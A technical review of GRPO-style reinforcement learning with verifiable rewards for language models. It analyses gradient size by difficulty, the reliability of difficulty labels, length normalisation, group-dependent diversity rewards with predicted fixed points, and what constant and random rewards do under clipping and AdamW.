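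The one-parameter model also gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.99 the same small update as one with a success rate of 0.01. An easy bin therefore has large gradients only while the model still gets some of its prompts wrong. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of a GRPO run on MATH across five difficulty bins. Easy questions began with large gradients that soon vanished, and hard questions began with small ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of groups with no update rose towards one as the model mastered more prompts. A ranking of bins by gradient size can therefore reverse during training.

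Some researchers use the advantages as a proxy for gradient size instead of computing gradients. *Harder Is Better* (2026) adds up their absolute values, which gives $2\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ for $k$ right responses out of $G$. For a group of eight, that is 8.0 when four are right and 5.3 when one is. This sum is proportional to the size of the update only if the responses' gradient terms point in similar directions. If the gradients were unrelated and of equal size before being weighted by the advantages, the update would have the same size in every group with both right and wrong responses, because GRPO's squared advantages always add up to $G$ in such groups.

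*Prompt replay* (2026) instead uses the reward variance $p(1-p)$, for advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, and concludes that prompts with a pass rate of 0.5 are best. Its derivation multiplies the average squared advantage by the average squared size of $\nabla\log\pi$. This product describes the gradients of single responses, including their noise, and can differ greatly from the size of the average gradient.

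A large gradient is also not necessarily useful. Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of OlympiadBench problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. It was 68.8% before training, 66.4% after 512 steps on easy problems and 69.9% after 512 steps on hard ones. With a Llama model, training only on hard problems lowered the share from 61.0% to 57.8%, while training on the full set lowered it to 50.4%.

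### Similarity between prompts

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, used gradient directions to study hard prompts that barely improve. They call a prompt hard if the initial model solves it less than 10% of the time. They call a hard prompt *unlearnable* if the final model still solves it less than 10% of the time, even though some responses during training were correct. In three models, 17% to 30% of hard prompts were unlearnable.

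More frequent rewards did not close the gap between learnable and unlearnable prompts. The researchers tested this by giving every prompt exactly one right and seven wrong responses per update, replaying old right responses where necessary. Loosening the clipping and removing the KL penalty did not help either.

Chen and colleagues then took 100 prompts from each class and sampled 1,000 responses per prompt from the initial model. They averaged the gradients of each prompt's correct responses and compared these averages between pairs of prompts. Easy prompts had very similar gradients, while the gradients of unlearnable prompts were not similar to those of other classes or to each other. They conclude that the model represents unlearnable problems poorly, so what it learns from other problems does not carry over to them.

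The comparison has a flaw: hard prompts yield fewer right responses, so their gradient estimates are noisier. Noise in two independent estimates does not change their expected dot product, but it inflates both sizes and so lowers the cosine similarity. For two prompts with $K$ right responses each and equal noise,

$$\text{measured similarity}\approx\text{true similarity}\times\frac{K}{K+V/\|\mu\|^2}.$$

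Suppose $V/\|\mu\|^2$ is 13. The measured similarity would then be 83% of the true similarity for prompts with 64 correct responses and 55% for prompts with 16. Even if the true similarities were equal, the measured similarity would be 1.5 times as high for the first group.

Chakma and colleagues tested how much the number of right responses affects the measured similarity. Out of 200 responses per prompt, the median number of right ones was 65 for easy prompts and 8 for unlearnable ones. The average similarity among easy prompts was 2.327 times that among unlearnable prompts. When they used exactly 11 right responses for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.539 (95% interval 1.26 to 1.88). On a logarithmic scale, this removed 48.9% of the gap (interval 29.3% to 71.2%). Using 4, 6 or 8 right responses per prompt also reduced the ratio, but it stayed above one.

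Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts, the easier ones, had 11 correct responses. According to the paper's appendix, both ratios were computed on these 28 prompts, so excluding the others does not explain why the second ratio is lower. But neither ratio describes the 43 excluded prompts.

Even with equal counts, some of the remaining gap is also noise if right responses to hard prompts vary more. One could check this by splitting each prompt's right responses in half and measuring how well the two halves agree. Chen and colleagues sampled five times as many responses per prompt, so noise probably explains less of the gap in their original result.

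### The reliability of difficulty labels

Which bin a prompt falls into also depends on sampling. With eight attempts and a threshold of 10%, a prompt counts as hard only if all eight fail. A prompt with a true pass rate of 20% therefore has a 17% chance of being counted as hard.

Chakma and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint twice, with 32 attempts per prompt each time. The overlap between the two sets of hard prompts, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.798. The overlap between separately trained models was 0.751, so resampling one model produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separate training runs.

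They also modelled how the expected overlap depends on the number of attempts for this model and these 1,023 MATH prompts.

| Attempts per prompt | 8 | 16 | 40 | 128 | 242 | 2,111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overlap | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

They made two predictions before collecting the data to test them. For 40 attempts the model predicted 0.813 and the measurement was 0.845. For 64 attempts it predicted 0.840 and the measurement was 0.874. Other datasets will need different numbers of attempts, depending on how many prompts lie near the threshold.

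Combining labels from several runs can make the labels worse. Among 292 prompts with a measured pass rate of at most 10%, single training runs each labelled between 145 and 150 as unlearnable. The published rule excludes a prompt if even one run never solved it, and with five runs it left 74 prompts. Excluding a prompt only if none of the five runs solved it left 228. Of the 218 prompts the published rule removed, the reference model solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts. Pooling all the attempts into one estimate of the pass rate avoids this problem.

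Unstable labels also affect the gradient results. When labels were based on eight attempts, redrawing only the labels produced a 95% range for the similarity ratio that was 0.41 wide, nearly as wide as the interval from ordinary sampling error. With 128 attempts, the range was 0.14 wide.

Learning on these prompts was still slow in the reanalysis, but "unlearnable" is too strong. Their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, about a third of the rate for learnable hard prompts. Too few updates cannot fully explain the slow learning, because 22% of the slow prompts contributed to at least as many steps as the average learnable prompt. These runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so the exact rates may differ under the original limit of 5,120.

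### Prompts with the same pass rate

Even an exact pass rate would not determine how training on a prompt affects the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports runs that each trained on a single problem. The starting model had solved ten of these problems in all eight attempts, ten in only some, and ten in none. Training on a problem it had solved at least once usually preserved or raised accuracy on other problems. Runs on the unsolved problems averaged a lower score, 32.61, and their effects ranged from strong improvement to severe damage.

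The responses suggest why. For one geometry problem, a rewarded response contained only the boxed answer 40. Another problem asks for the total cost of pills over 14 days, but the answer key gives the cost for one day. The model calculated the correct total and got no reward. A prompt can therefore have a low pass rate because its answer key is wrong, and training then reinforces the rare response that makes the same mistake. In a group of eight, GRPO gives a lone rewarded response an advantage of 2.65 whether or not its reasoning is sound.

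Some of the spread may still come from difficulty, since a problem the model fails eight times can have a pass rate near zero or near 20%. Ten problems per level are also too few to show how common the harmful ones are.

A bin's average pass rate hides differences between its prompts. Zhou and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains at least one correct response as $1-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate. For a pass rate of 0.01 and a group of eight, this is 7.7%. The formula is exact for one prompt with independently sampled responses, but it overstates the chance when $p$ is the average of a bin whose prompts have different pass rates. If one prompt in ten has a pass rate of 0.1 and the rest are never solved, the average is also 0.01, but only 5.7% of groups contain a correct response.

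### Gradient size and noise by length

For length, the result depends on whether one adds up or averages the token gradients. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) added them up in *VL Norm*. They sampled 128 responses to a mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, computed each response's gradient without dividing by length, and measured its squared distance from the average gradient. The expected value of this squared distance is the variance, which grew roughly in proportion to length. They saw the same pattern for a few other questions and in two of the model's layers.

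Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, instead measured the gradient of a response's negative log-probability averaged over tokens, which does not involve the advantage. They found that this gradient shrinks with length. The last two columns of the table below show their approximate norms converted to norms of the summed gradient.

| Mean tokens | Norm of averaged gradient | Norm of summed gradient | Squared norm of sum, per token |
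|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 180 | 45,000 | 8.1 million |
| 500 | 130 | 65,000 | 8.5 million |
| 750 | 105 | 78,750 | 8.3 million |
| 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 8.1 million |

The two findings agree. If the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated and similar in size, the squared norm of their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens $T$, so the norm grows as $\sqrt T$. Dividing the sum by $T$ gives the average, whose norm shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Going from 250 to 1,000 tokens would therefore double the norm of the sum and halve the norm of the average.

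The scaling only requires token gradients to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than the independence that Wen and colleagues call a loose analogy. When a model samples from its own distribution, the expected gradient of the next token's log-probability is exactly zero, whatever tokens came before. The gradients of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, at least before one sorts responses by length. Multiplying them by an advantage that depends on the whole response can reintroduce some correlation, which He and colleagues assume is negligible.

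Random token gradients alone would make the averaged gradient smaller on longer responses, so a smaller average does not show that the model learns less from them. The growth of the summed gradient with length is also mostly noise.

This noise is a reason to divide by length. He and colleagues compare rules by the ratio of the update's standard deviation to the size of its mean. For two responses of 100 and 400 tokens, their formulas give about 25% more relative noise without length division than with it. They propose weights proportional to $1/|y_i|$ that sum to a constant, and describe the result as unbiased.

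That conclusion requires the expected gradient to be the same at every response length. It generally is not, because right and wrong responses differ in length. Within a group, the proposed weights are also proportional to those from GRPO's division by length, so they still penalize each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model reached a best accuracy of 84.7% with the new rule and 81.1% with GRPO's length division. Removing the length bias cannot be the reason for this gain, because a constant divisor also removes the bias and gave a best accuracy of only 78.1%. On mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, the constant divisor and GRPO's length division were almost level, at 57.6% and 57.3%.

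## Testing a derived objective with rewards built for the purpose

A derived objective predicts where training will stop, and a training run can test that prediction. Rewards for correct answers make this a poor test, because the arcsine objective and the plain pass rate both peak when the model is always right. A better test needs a reward that is highest for some mixture of answers. Two papers from late 2026 use such rewards, and in both, a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group.

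### A bonus for differing from the group

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, and some developers counter this by rewarding responses that differ from the rest of their group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO does with such a reward. In their simplest case, each answer has a fixed quality $f$, and a response earns a bonus for the share of other responses that give a different answer:

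$$r_i=f(y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1[y_j\neq y_i].$$

The group mean that GRPO subtracts is no longer a harmless baseline, because response $i$ changes the other responses' bonuses and therefore the mean.

With two responses, both get the same diversity bonus, so it cancels in the advantage. The first response's advantage is $\tfrac12\big(f(y_1)-f(y_2)\big)$ for any value of $\lambda$, so GRPO trains on quality alone.

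In larger groups part of the bonus survives. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$. A response with answer $a$ earns an expected bonus of $\lambda(1-\pi(a))$. It also adds $\lambda/(G-1)$ to the reward of every other response that differs from it, which comes to another $\lambda(1-\pi(a))$ on average. The gradient of the group's mean reward counts both, so it gives $\lambda(1-\pi(a))$ a weight of $w=2$. GRPO counts the response's own bonus and subtracts the average of what the others gained, which leaves

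$$w=1-\frac{1}{G-1}=\frac{G-2}{G-1}.$$

This is zero for groups of two, a third of the correct weight for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight, and it is always less than half. A designer might instead want to credit each response only for its own bonus, with the other responses held fixed. The correct weight would then be $w=1$, which GRPO doesn't reach either.

### Where training stops

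Training reaches a *fixed point*, where the model stops changing, when every answer the model still gives earns the same credit, $f(a)+w\lambda(1-\pi(a))$. If one answer earned more, the update would make it more common, which would shrink its bonus.

Take four answers with qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with $\lambda=1$ and groups of four, so that $w=2/3$. Suppose that only the first two answers survive. Equal credit requires

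$$1-\tfrac23\pi_1=0.5-\tfrac23\pi_2,$$

so $\pi_1-\pi_2=0.75$. The two probabilities add up to one, which gives 0.875 and 0.125. Both sides of the equation then equal 0.417. The other two answers have qualities below this, so they cannot return.

Gao and colleagues tested such predictions on Qwen3.5-9B, making each prediction before running the experiment. The model answered four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read the exact probability of each answer instead of estimating it from samples. They trained the model on 128 prompts for 500 steps. The table gives the probabilities of the four answers for $\lambda=1$. Team-GRPO is their corrected method, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's mean reward.

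| Update rule | Group size | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no standard-deviation division | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, no standard-deviation division | 4 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878, 0.122, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, no standard-deviation division | 8 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797, 0.203, 0, 0 |
| GRPO with the division | 4 | 0.686, 0.314, 0, 0 | 0.695, 0.305, 0, 0 |
| GRPO with the division | 8 | 0.713, 0.287, 0, 0 | 0.717, 0.283, 0, 0 |
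| REINFORCE, no group baseline | 4 | 0.750, 0.250, 0, 0 | 0.750, 0.248, 0.002, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.532, 0.288, 0.136, 0.045 |

A formula predicted the four probabilities for twelve runs, and in each run the errors added up to at most 0.018. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 with groups of two still left all the probability on the best answer. With groups of four, tripling $\lambda$ made up for the missing two thirds of the bonus and brought GRPO to the same mixture as Team-GRPO, as the formula predicts.

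Gao and colleagues computed the fixed points for standard-deviation division numerically, but with two surviving answers and groups of four responses, one can find the fixed point by hand. The push in the next table is the total advantage of all responses that give the best answer.

| Copies of the best answer | Reward, best answer | Reward, second answer | Push, no division | Push, with division |
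|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.83 | +0.875 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.17 | +0.500 | +2.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.50 | −0.125 | −1.73 |

When three responses give the best answer, the fourth gets a slightly higher reward than they do. The division removes the size of the gap, so this small disadvantage for the best answer counts as much as its large advantage in the first row. If the best answer has probability $p$, the three rows occur with probabilities $4p(1-p)^3$, $6p^2(1-p)^2$ and $4p^3(1-p)$. Without division, the average push is zero at $p=0.875$. With division, it is zero when $\sqrt3\,(2p-1)=3p(1-p)$, which gives $p=0.686$.

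Increasing the group size from four to eight should therefore lower the best answer's probability without the division and raise it with the division. In the trained models, the probability fell from 0.878 to 0.797 without the division and rose from 0.695 to 0.717 with it.

These runs made one update per batch. In simulations that replaced the language model with a small table of probabilities, clipping and up to eight passes over each batch moved the result by at most 0.074, summed over the four answers. The fixed points of GRPO and Team-GRPO were 0.50 to 1.10 apart on the same measure.

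### Matching survey answers

Gao and colleagues' second task has a different target for every prompt. It uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answers as a random adult from a given country. The reward for response $y_i$ is $2t(y_i)$ minus the share of other responses in the group that give the same answer, where $t(y_i)$ is the share of people surveyed in that country who gave that answer. The average reward is highest when the model's distribution of answers matches the survey's.

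With groups of two, the penalty for agreement cancels out, and the theory predicts that GRPO will move to the most popular answer. After 200 steps, at least 90% of the model's samples agreed with one another on 97% of test items. GRPO raised the squared error against the survey from 0.197 before training to 0.491, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.081. With groups of eight, the error was still 0.179 after GRPO, compared with 0.077 after Team-GRPO.

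Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured probabilities of the most common answer had a correlation of 0.995. The measured values averaged 0.05 below the predictions, which the correlation does not reflect because it ignores constant offsets. The theory ranked the configurations almost perfectly here, but its predicted values were less accurate than on the four-option prompts.

### One score for the whole group

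In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted a model to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was bad at this. When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, it gave heads a probability of 0.678.

An obvious reward, which compares the group's answers with the target and gives every response the same score, produces zero advantages because the rewards are all equal. In a ten-step pilot, the score was the negative of the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), and the logged gradient norm was zero at every step.

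To get a signal, they drew 256 responses to one prompt, split them into four subgroups of 64, and gave each response its subgroup's score minus the mean of the four scores. They prove that the average update reduces the expected distance between the target and a sample of 64 answers. This distance differs from the one between the target and the model's probabilities, because even a perfect model produces samples that miss the target by chance.

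A smaller case shows the problem. Suppose the target is 10% heads, the subgroups have four responses, and the model is perfect.

| Heads among four | Probability | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.2916 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

The perfect model's expected distance is 0.131. A model that never outputs heads always has a distance of 0.10, so it scores better under this objective. With a fair coin, the perfect model's expected distance would be 0.1875, compared with 0.5 for a model that always gives the same side. Sampling error therefore does the most harm when an answer is too rare to appear reliably in a subgroup. For subgroups of 64, Arabi and colleagues construct a target with 64 rare answers that share a total probability of 0.1. The perfect model's expected distance is 0.1056, and dropping all the rare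 answers lowers it to 0.1.

Training with the repaired reward did not change the median distance on the main set of targets, which stayed at 0.55. The objective's bias cannot fully explain this. The paper's bound places the objective's minimum for any coin within 0.0625 of the target, yet the median error on the coin targets, after subtracting a perfect model's sampling error, rose from 0.361 to 0.440. A weak signal is a likelier cause. All 64 responses in a subgroup share one score, so random variation in the other 63 obscures the effect of any single response. The advantages had a standard deviation of only 0.031, below the theoretical maximum of 0.054. These runs also used one prompt per step, compared with four for the other rewards.

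Their solution gives each response its own reward,

$$A_i=2\big(q(y_i)-\hat p_{-i}(y_i)\big),$$

where $q$ is the target probability of its answer and $\hat p_{-i}$ is the share of the *other* responses with that answer. On average, this follows the gradient that reduces the squared distance to the target. It lowered the median error on the main training targets from 0.477 to 0.101, again after subtracting sampling error.

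GRPO still subtracts the group's mean from this reward, which adds a small bias towards fewer distinct answers. Arabi and colleagues calculate that this bias moves the fixed point by at most $1/(G-2)$, or 0.016 for groups of 64. Gao and colleagues derived the same bias and tested it in small groups, where it should matter more. With groups of four, the centred reward ended with a squared error of 0.096 on the survey questions, compared with 0.074 for Team-GRPO. With groups of eight, where the theory predicts almost no gap, the errors were 0.073 and 0.077.

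Another variant kept only the sign of $A_i$. With groups of 64, the smallest nonzero share among the other responses is 1/63. For any answer with a target probability below that, the sign depends only on whether another response gave the same answer, so it cannot distinguish a target probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01. The derivation therefore predicts that this variant will fail on targets with many rare answers and succeed on the rest. The median distance on targets with many rare answers ended at 0.60 with the sign and 0.10 with the full reward, compared with 0.151 and 0.132 on the other targets.

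### Numerical predictions and ablations

An ablation, which removes one part of a method and compares the results, usually tests only the direction of a predicted change, not its size. Liu and colleagues expected wrong answers to become shorter when they removed GRPO's two divisions, and the answers did, but many different amounts of shortening would have been consistent with their explanation. Other explanations can also predict a change in the same direction.

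The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) pointed out that better measurement makes numerical predictions harder to confirm, because it reveals smaller errors. But it makes directional predictions easier to confirm, because almost any change has some effect and a precise enough experiment will detect it.

On the four-option prompts with groups of four, the derivation predicted a probability of 0.875 for the best answer, and the model ended at 0.878. The broader claim that GRPO gives less varied answers than the stated reward calls for would have fit any probability between about 0.54 and 1. The result also rules out the 0.750 expected without a group baseline and the 0.686 expected with standard-deviation division. The collapse with groups of two is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can make a model repeat one answer for other reasons.

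A close match is impressive only if the theory could have failed to match. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, warn that a theory with adjustable parameters may be able to fit any plausible result. Gao and colleagues had nothing to adjust, since they had chosen the qualities, $\lambda$ and the group size themselves. By contrast, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model the average reward during training as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. Their curves match the rewards of three language models well, with $R^2$ of at least 0.91, but they had fitted the curves to those same rewards. They tested the riskier predictions, about when training starts to oscillate or becomes unstable, only on a toy problem in which the oscillator model's main assumption holds exactly.

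A confirmed derivation shows what the update rule does under stated assumptions, but ablations are still needed to find out how much that matters on the real task.

### From single letters to long reasoning

Some of these results hold for responses of any length. In a group of two, the diversity bonus cancels when the rewards are computed, regardless of the responses' text. Arabi and colleagues also prove that if the advantages depend only on the final answers, the average update depends only on the model's distribution over those answers, however many different texts lead to each one. This requires long and short responses to have equal weight, so it would not hold under GRPO's division by response length. Both papers divided by a constant instead.

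The predicted stopping points are less likely to carry over, because they assume that the model can give each answer any probability and that training continues until nothing changes. These conditions were easy to meet on the four-option prompts because every prompt rewarded the same mixture. On even slightly harder tasks, training fell short of the predicted stopping points. Arabi and colleagues' reward has a fixed point within 0.016 of the target, but after 600 steps the median error on Poisson distributions, whose answers are whole numbers with no upper limit, was still 0.421.

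For free-form text of up to 512 tokens, Gao and colleagues could predict only directions. They multiplied a quality score by $1+\lambda D$, where $D$ is a response's average distance in meaning from the others. For groups of two, the advantage is

$$\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda D),$$

so a larger $\lambda$ amplifies the difference in quality, most of all in the most varied pairs. More weight on diversity should then make GRPO's answers *less* diverse. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.25 to 1 to 2, the average distance late in training fell from 0.193 to 0.186 to 0.147. With Team-GRPO it rose with $\lambda$. Few other explanations would predict that pattern, which makes it a stronger test than most directional ones.

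Neither paper trained a model on long chains of reasoning with a group-dependent reward. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses such a reward to train reasoning models to explore. It scores sets of responses and derives an unbiased credit for each response. Gao and colleagues calculated what ordinary GRPO would do with Poly-EPO's objective, which multiplies correctness by the number of different strategies in the set. On a small set of possible answers, GRPO would reach 67% of Team-GRPO's score with groups of two, 53% with four and 44% with eight, because it settles on a single correct strategy. Larger groups normally help, so a training run on real reasoning problems could easily refute the predicted decline.

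## What constant and random rewards should do

When the reward is constant or set by a coin toss, every model earns the same score on average. The gradient of the expected stated reward is therefore zero everywhere, and any change in the model must have another cause. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues use random rewards to test algorithms for this reason. If an update rule follows the stated reward, accuracy should stay flat when averaged over many runs. Interpreting such a run requires knowing which parts of the rule still change the model when the reward carries no information.

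### Constant rewards

With a group-mean baseline, a constant reward makes every advantage zero, as in a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of GRPO's gradient is then exactly zero at any parameter values, with or without clipping. This holds for every batch, so the reward adds no noise. If the run also has no KL penalty, no weight decay and no gradients left over from earlier training, the parameters should not change, so a constant reward is an easy way to check the code for errors.

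Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, usually has little effect. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay strength of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the parameters by 0.01%.

Leftover momentum matters when a constant reward follows ordinary training. The formula that Fontana and colleagues derive for clipped updates also applies here. The $k$-th step after the gradient vanishes is $(\beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2})^k$ times as long as the last ordinary one, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the decay rates of AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, these steps add up to about 12 ordinary steps, and with $\beta_2=0.999$ to about 9. The formula leaves out weight decay and the KL penalty, and it assumes that $\epsilon$, the small constant in AdamW's denominator, is negligible. *ANCORA* (2026) notes that zero gradients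 are common when successes are rare. If one response in 256 succeeds, about 97% of groups of eight give no gradient.

GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence is zero when the model equals its reference, and so is the estimate's gradient. A model that starts at the reference should therefore stay there under a constant reward, however strong the KL penalty. This makes it harder to explain why Fatemi and colleagues saw response length collapse on unsolvable problems, because shorter responses can reduce the penalty only after something else has moved the model away from the reference. Small numerical differences between two computations of the same probabilities could be the cause, since AdamW can enlarge very small gradients.

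Without a baseline, a constant reward $c$ has the same effect as the equal advantages discussed for PPO. The updates cancel on average unless dividing by response length weights them unequally, in which case the average update is $c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y[1/|y|]$. This shortens responses if $c$ is positive and lengthens them if it is negative. *TSBPO* (2026) gives an example with two possible responses, one token and two tokens long. If the longer one has probability $q$, the average of $1/|y|$ is $1-q/2$ and the update is $-\tfrac{c}{2}\nabla q$, so a positive constant makes the longer response rarer even though both earn the same reward.

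The effect is strongest for short responses. Cutting a response from 100 tokens to 50 raises $1/|y|$ by 0.01, while cutting one from 1,000 to 500 raises it by only 0.001. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, as DAPO does, weakens the effect by a factor of about $G$, because each response contributes only a small part of that total.

The cancellation that occurs without length division also requires sampling responses from the model's full distribution. Many systems sample with a top-p setting of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each position. A positive constant reward without a baseline then raises the probability of the remaining tokens and makes the model more deterministic, while a negative constant makes it less so.

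A constant reward can enter a run unnoticed. The random-reward runs in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) include a term that resembles a KL penalty, $\beta(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over the sampled tokens. The reference probabilities are fixed, so they drop out of the gradient, and the term acts as a constant reward of $-\beta$ without a baseline. According to the paper's appendix, top-p sampling and varying response lengths can keep this term from averaging to zero. The effect was probably small with $\beta=0.01$, but the correctness runs used for comparison had $\beta=0$ and so lacked it entirely.

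### Random rewards with a group baseline

The usual random reward is a fair coin: each response gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of the prompt and of its own text. Suppose GRPO turns these rewards into advantages $A_i$ and multiplies each response's term by a weight $w_i$ that depends only on the responses. When every probability ratio equals one, the reward part of the update is

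$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_iA_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Now hold the responses fixed and average over the coin tosses. Only the advantages vary, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid y_1,\dots,y_G]=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,\mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The coins are interchangeable, so every response has the same expected advantage. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so that expected advantage must be zero, and the whole sum vanishes.

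Dividing by length changes only $w_i$, to $1/|y_i|$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages, but they remain interchangeable and still add up to zero. The average update is therefore zero with either division or both. The proof does not require the coin to be fair, and it also holds under top-p sampling. Mao and colleagues prove the result for advantages that depend only on the rewards, and extend it to averaging over all tokens in a group.

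In a group of two responses, suppose one has 100 tokens and the other has 400. If only the short one gets a reward, each of its tokens gets a weight of $+0.01$ and each token in the long one gets $-0.0025$. If only the long one gets a reward, both signs flip. These two outcomes are equally likely, and there is no update when both or neither get a reward. The long response gets a smaller penalty per token, but it gets a smaller reward per token equally often. Under a correctness reward the signs would not flip, because a wrong answer never gets the reward.

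The length bias that Liu and colleagues described therefore has no effect on average in a random-reward run, so the run can neither confirm nor refute their account, whether or not responses grow longer. The difficulty weighting also disappears, because the coin comes up heads half the time for easy and hard prompts alike. Dividing by the standard deviation then roughly doubles every update, regardless of the prompt's difficulty. Oertell and colleagues suspect that clipping and normalisation caused the changes they saw under PPO and GRPO, but by this proof, normalisation cannot produce an average push from the reward while the ratios equal one.

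Without a baseline, constant and random rewards can affect response length. A reward that is 1 with probability $\gamma$ equals a constant reward of $\gamma$ plus noise that averages zero, so it shortens responses when training divides by response length. The same can happen in PPO until its value network has learned to predict $\gamma$.

Random rewards also guarantee that any gain in accuracy comes about without the reward indicating which answers are correct, whatever the optimizer or clipping rule. To show this, Mao and colleagues imagine two runs with the same random draws but different answer checkers. Because training never uses the checker, both runs produce the same responses, rewards and parameters at every step.

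### Why clipping escapes the proof

The proof holds only if the weight does not depend on the reward. Clipping breaks this condition because whether it removes a token's gradient depends on the sign of the advantage. The table shows the multiplier on a token's gradient for a clipping band from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Probability ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.625 |
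| 1.00 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.375 |

The averages in the last column apply when the coin is independent of the ratio. This holds if a system splits a batch into several parts and uses each response once. The model has changed by the time the system reaches the later parts, but the rewards for the responses in those parts have not yet influenced it. If a token's probability has moved too far, clipping then pushes it back towards its old value.

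When a system makes several passes over the same responses, the ratio also depends on the random rewards, because earlier passes have probably made the tokens in rewarded responses more likely. The simple average then no longer applies, and even without clipping, the second pass's update need not average exactly zero.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of clipping on policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are. In the paper's simplified model, the unclipped part of the update does not change entropy to first order under random rewards. The remaining first-order effects come from clipping probability increases and clipping probability decreases. The direction of these effects depends on the shape of the model's token distribution. Whether they explain any gain in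 accuracy is a separate, disputed question.

Making a single update per batch should switch clipping off, but this needs checking. Mao and colleagues made one update per group, yet in their newer experiments 1,057 of 434,000 steps had at least one token with a probability ratio outside the clipping band. Their code computed the old probabilities in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode, which may explain this. Clipping acted in at most that many steps, because it changes the gradient for a token outside the band only when the advantage has a particular sign.

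### How far one run can move

Individual updates can still be large when their average is zero. For groups of eight with rewards set by a fair coin, the average squared advantage is $1-2^{-7}=0.992$, the same as for a prompt that the model solves half the time. A random-reward run therefore gets advantages of ordinary size, but their signs are random.

AdamW then makes the scale of the gradient almost irrelevant. The scaling result of Fontana and colleagues requires that there be no KL penalty and that $\epsilon$ be negligible compared with $\phi\sqrt{\hat v}$, where $\phi$ is the factor multiplying all rewards and $\hat v$ is the running average of the squared gradient. PyTorch's default is $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$. In one RLVR run, *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found values of $\sqrt v$ that were small and varied between parameters by only about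 $2\times10^{-7}$. An $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ could easily exceed such values, and small gradients would then produce small steps.

When $\epsilon$ is negligible, pure noise produces sizable steps. Suppose a parameter's gradients are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. With $\beta_1=0.9$, the running average of the gradient has a standard deviation of about $0.23s$, and the denominator is close to $s$. The parameter therefore typically moves by 0.23 learning rates per step, however small $s$ is. After 500 steps, it is typically $\sqrt{500}\approx22$ learning rates from its start, compared with 500 for a perfectly consistent gradient.

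AdamW can also turn gradients that average zero into a steady drift. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs an example from skewed random gradients. If a gradient is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, its mean is zero, but an optimizer with no memory that divides each gradient by its own size would take steps of +1 and −1, which average $-\tfrac13$. Adam's longer memory weakens this effect but does not remove it. A fair coin gives some protection against the drift because swapping heads and tails exactly reverses the reward gradient, which makes the noise symmetric while the model stays nearly the same, but this symmetry is lost if the coin rewards only one response in ten.

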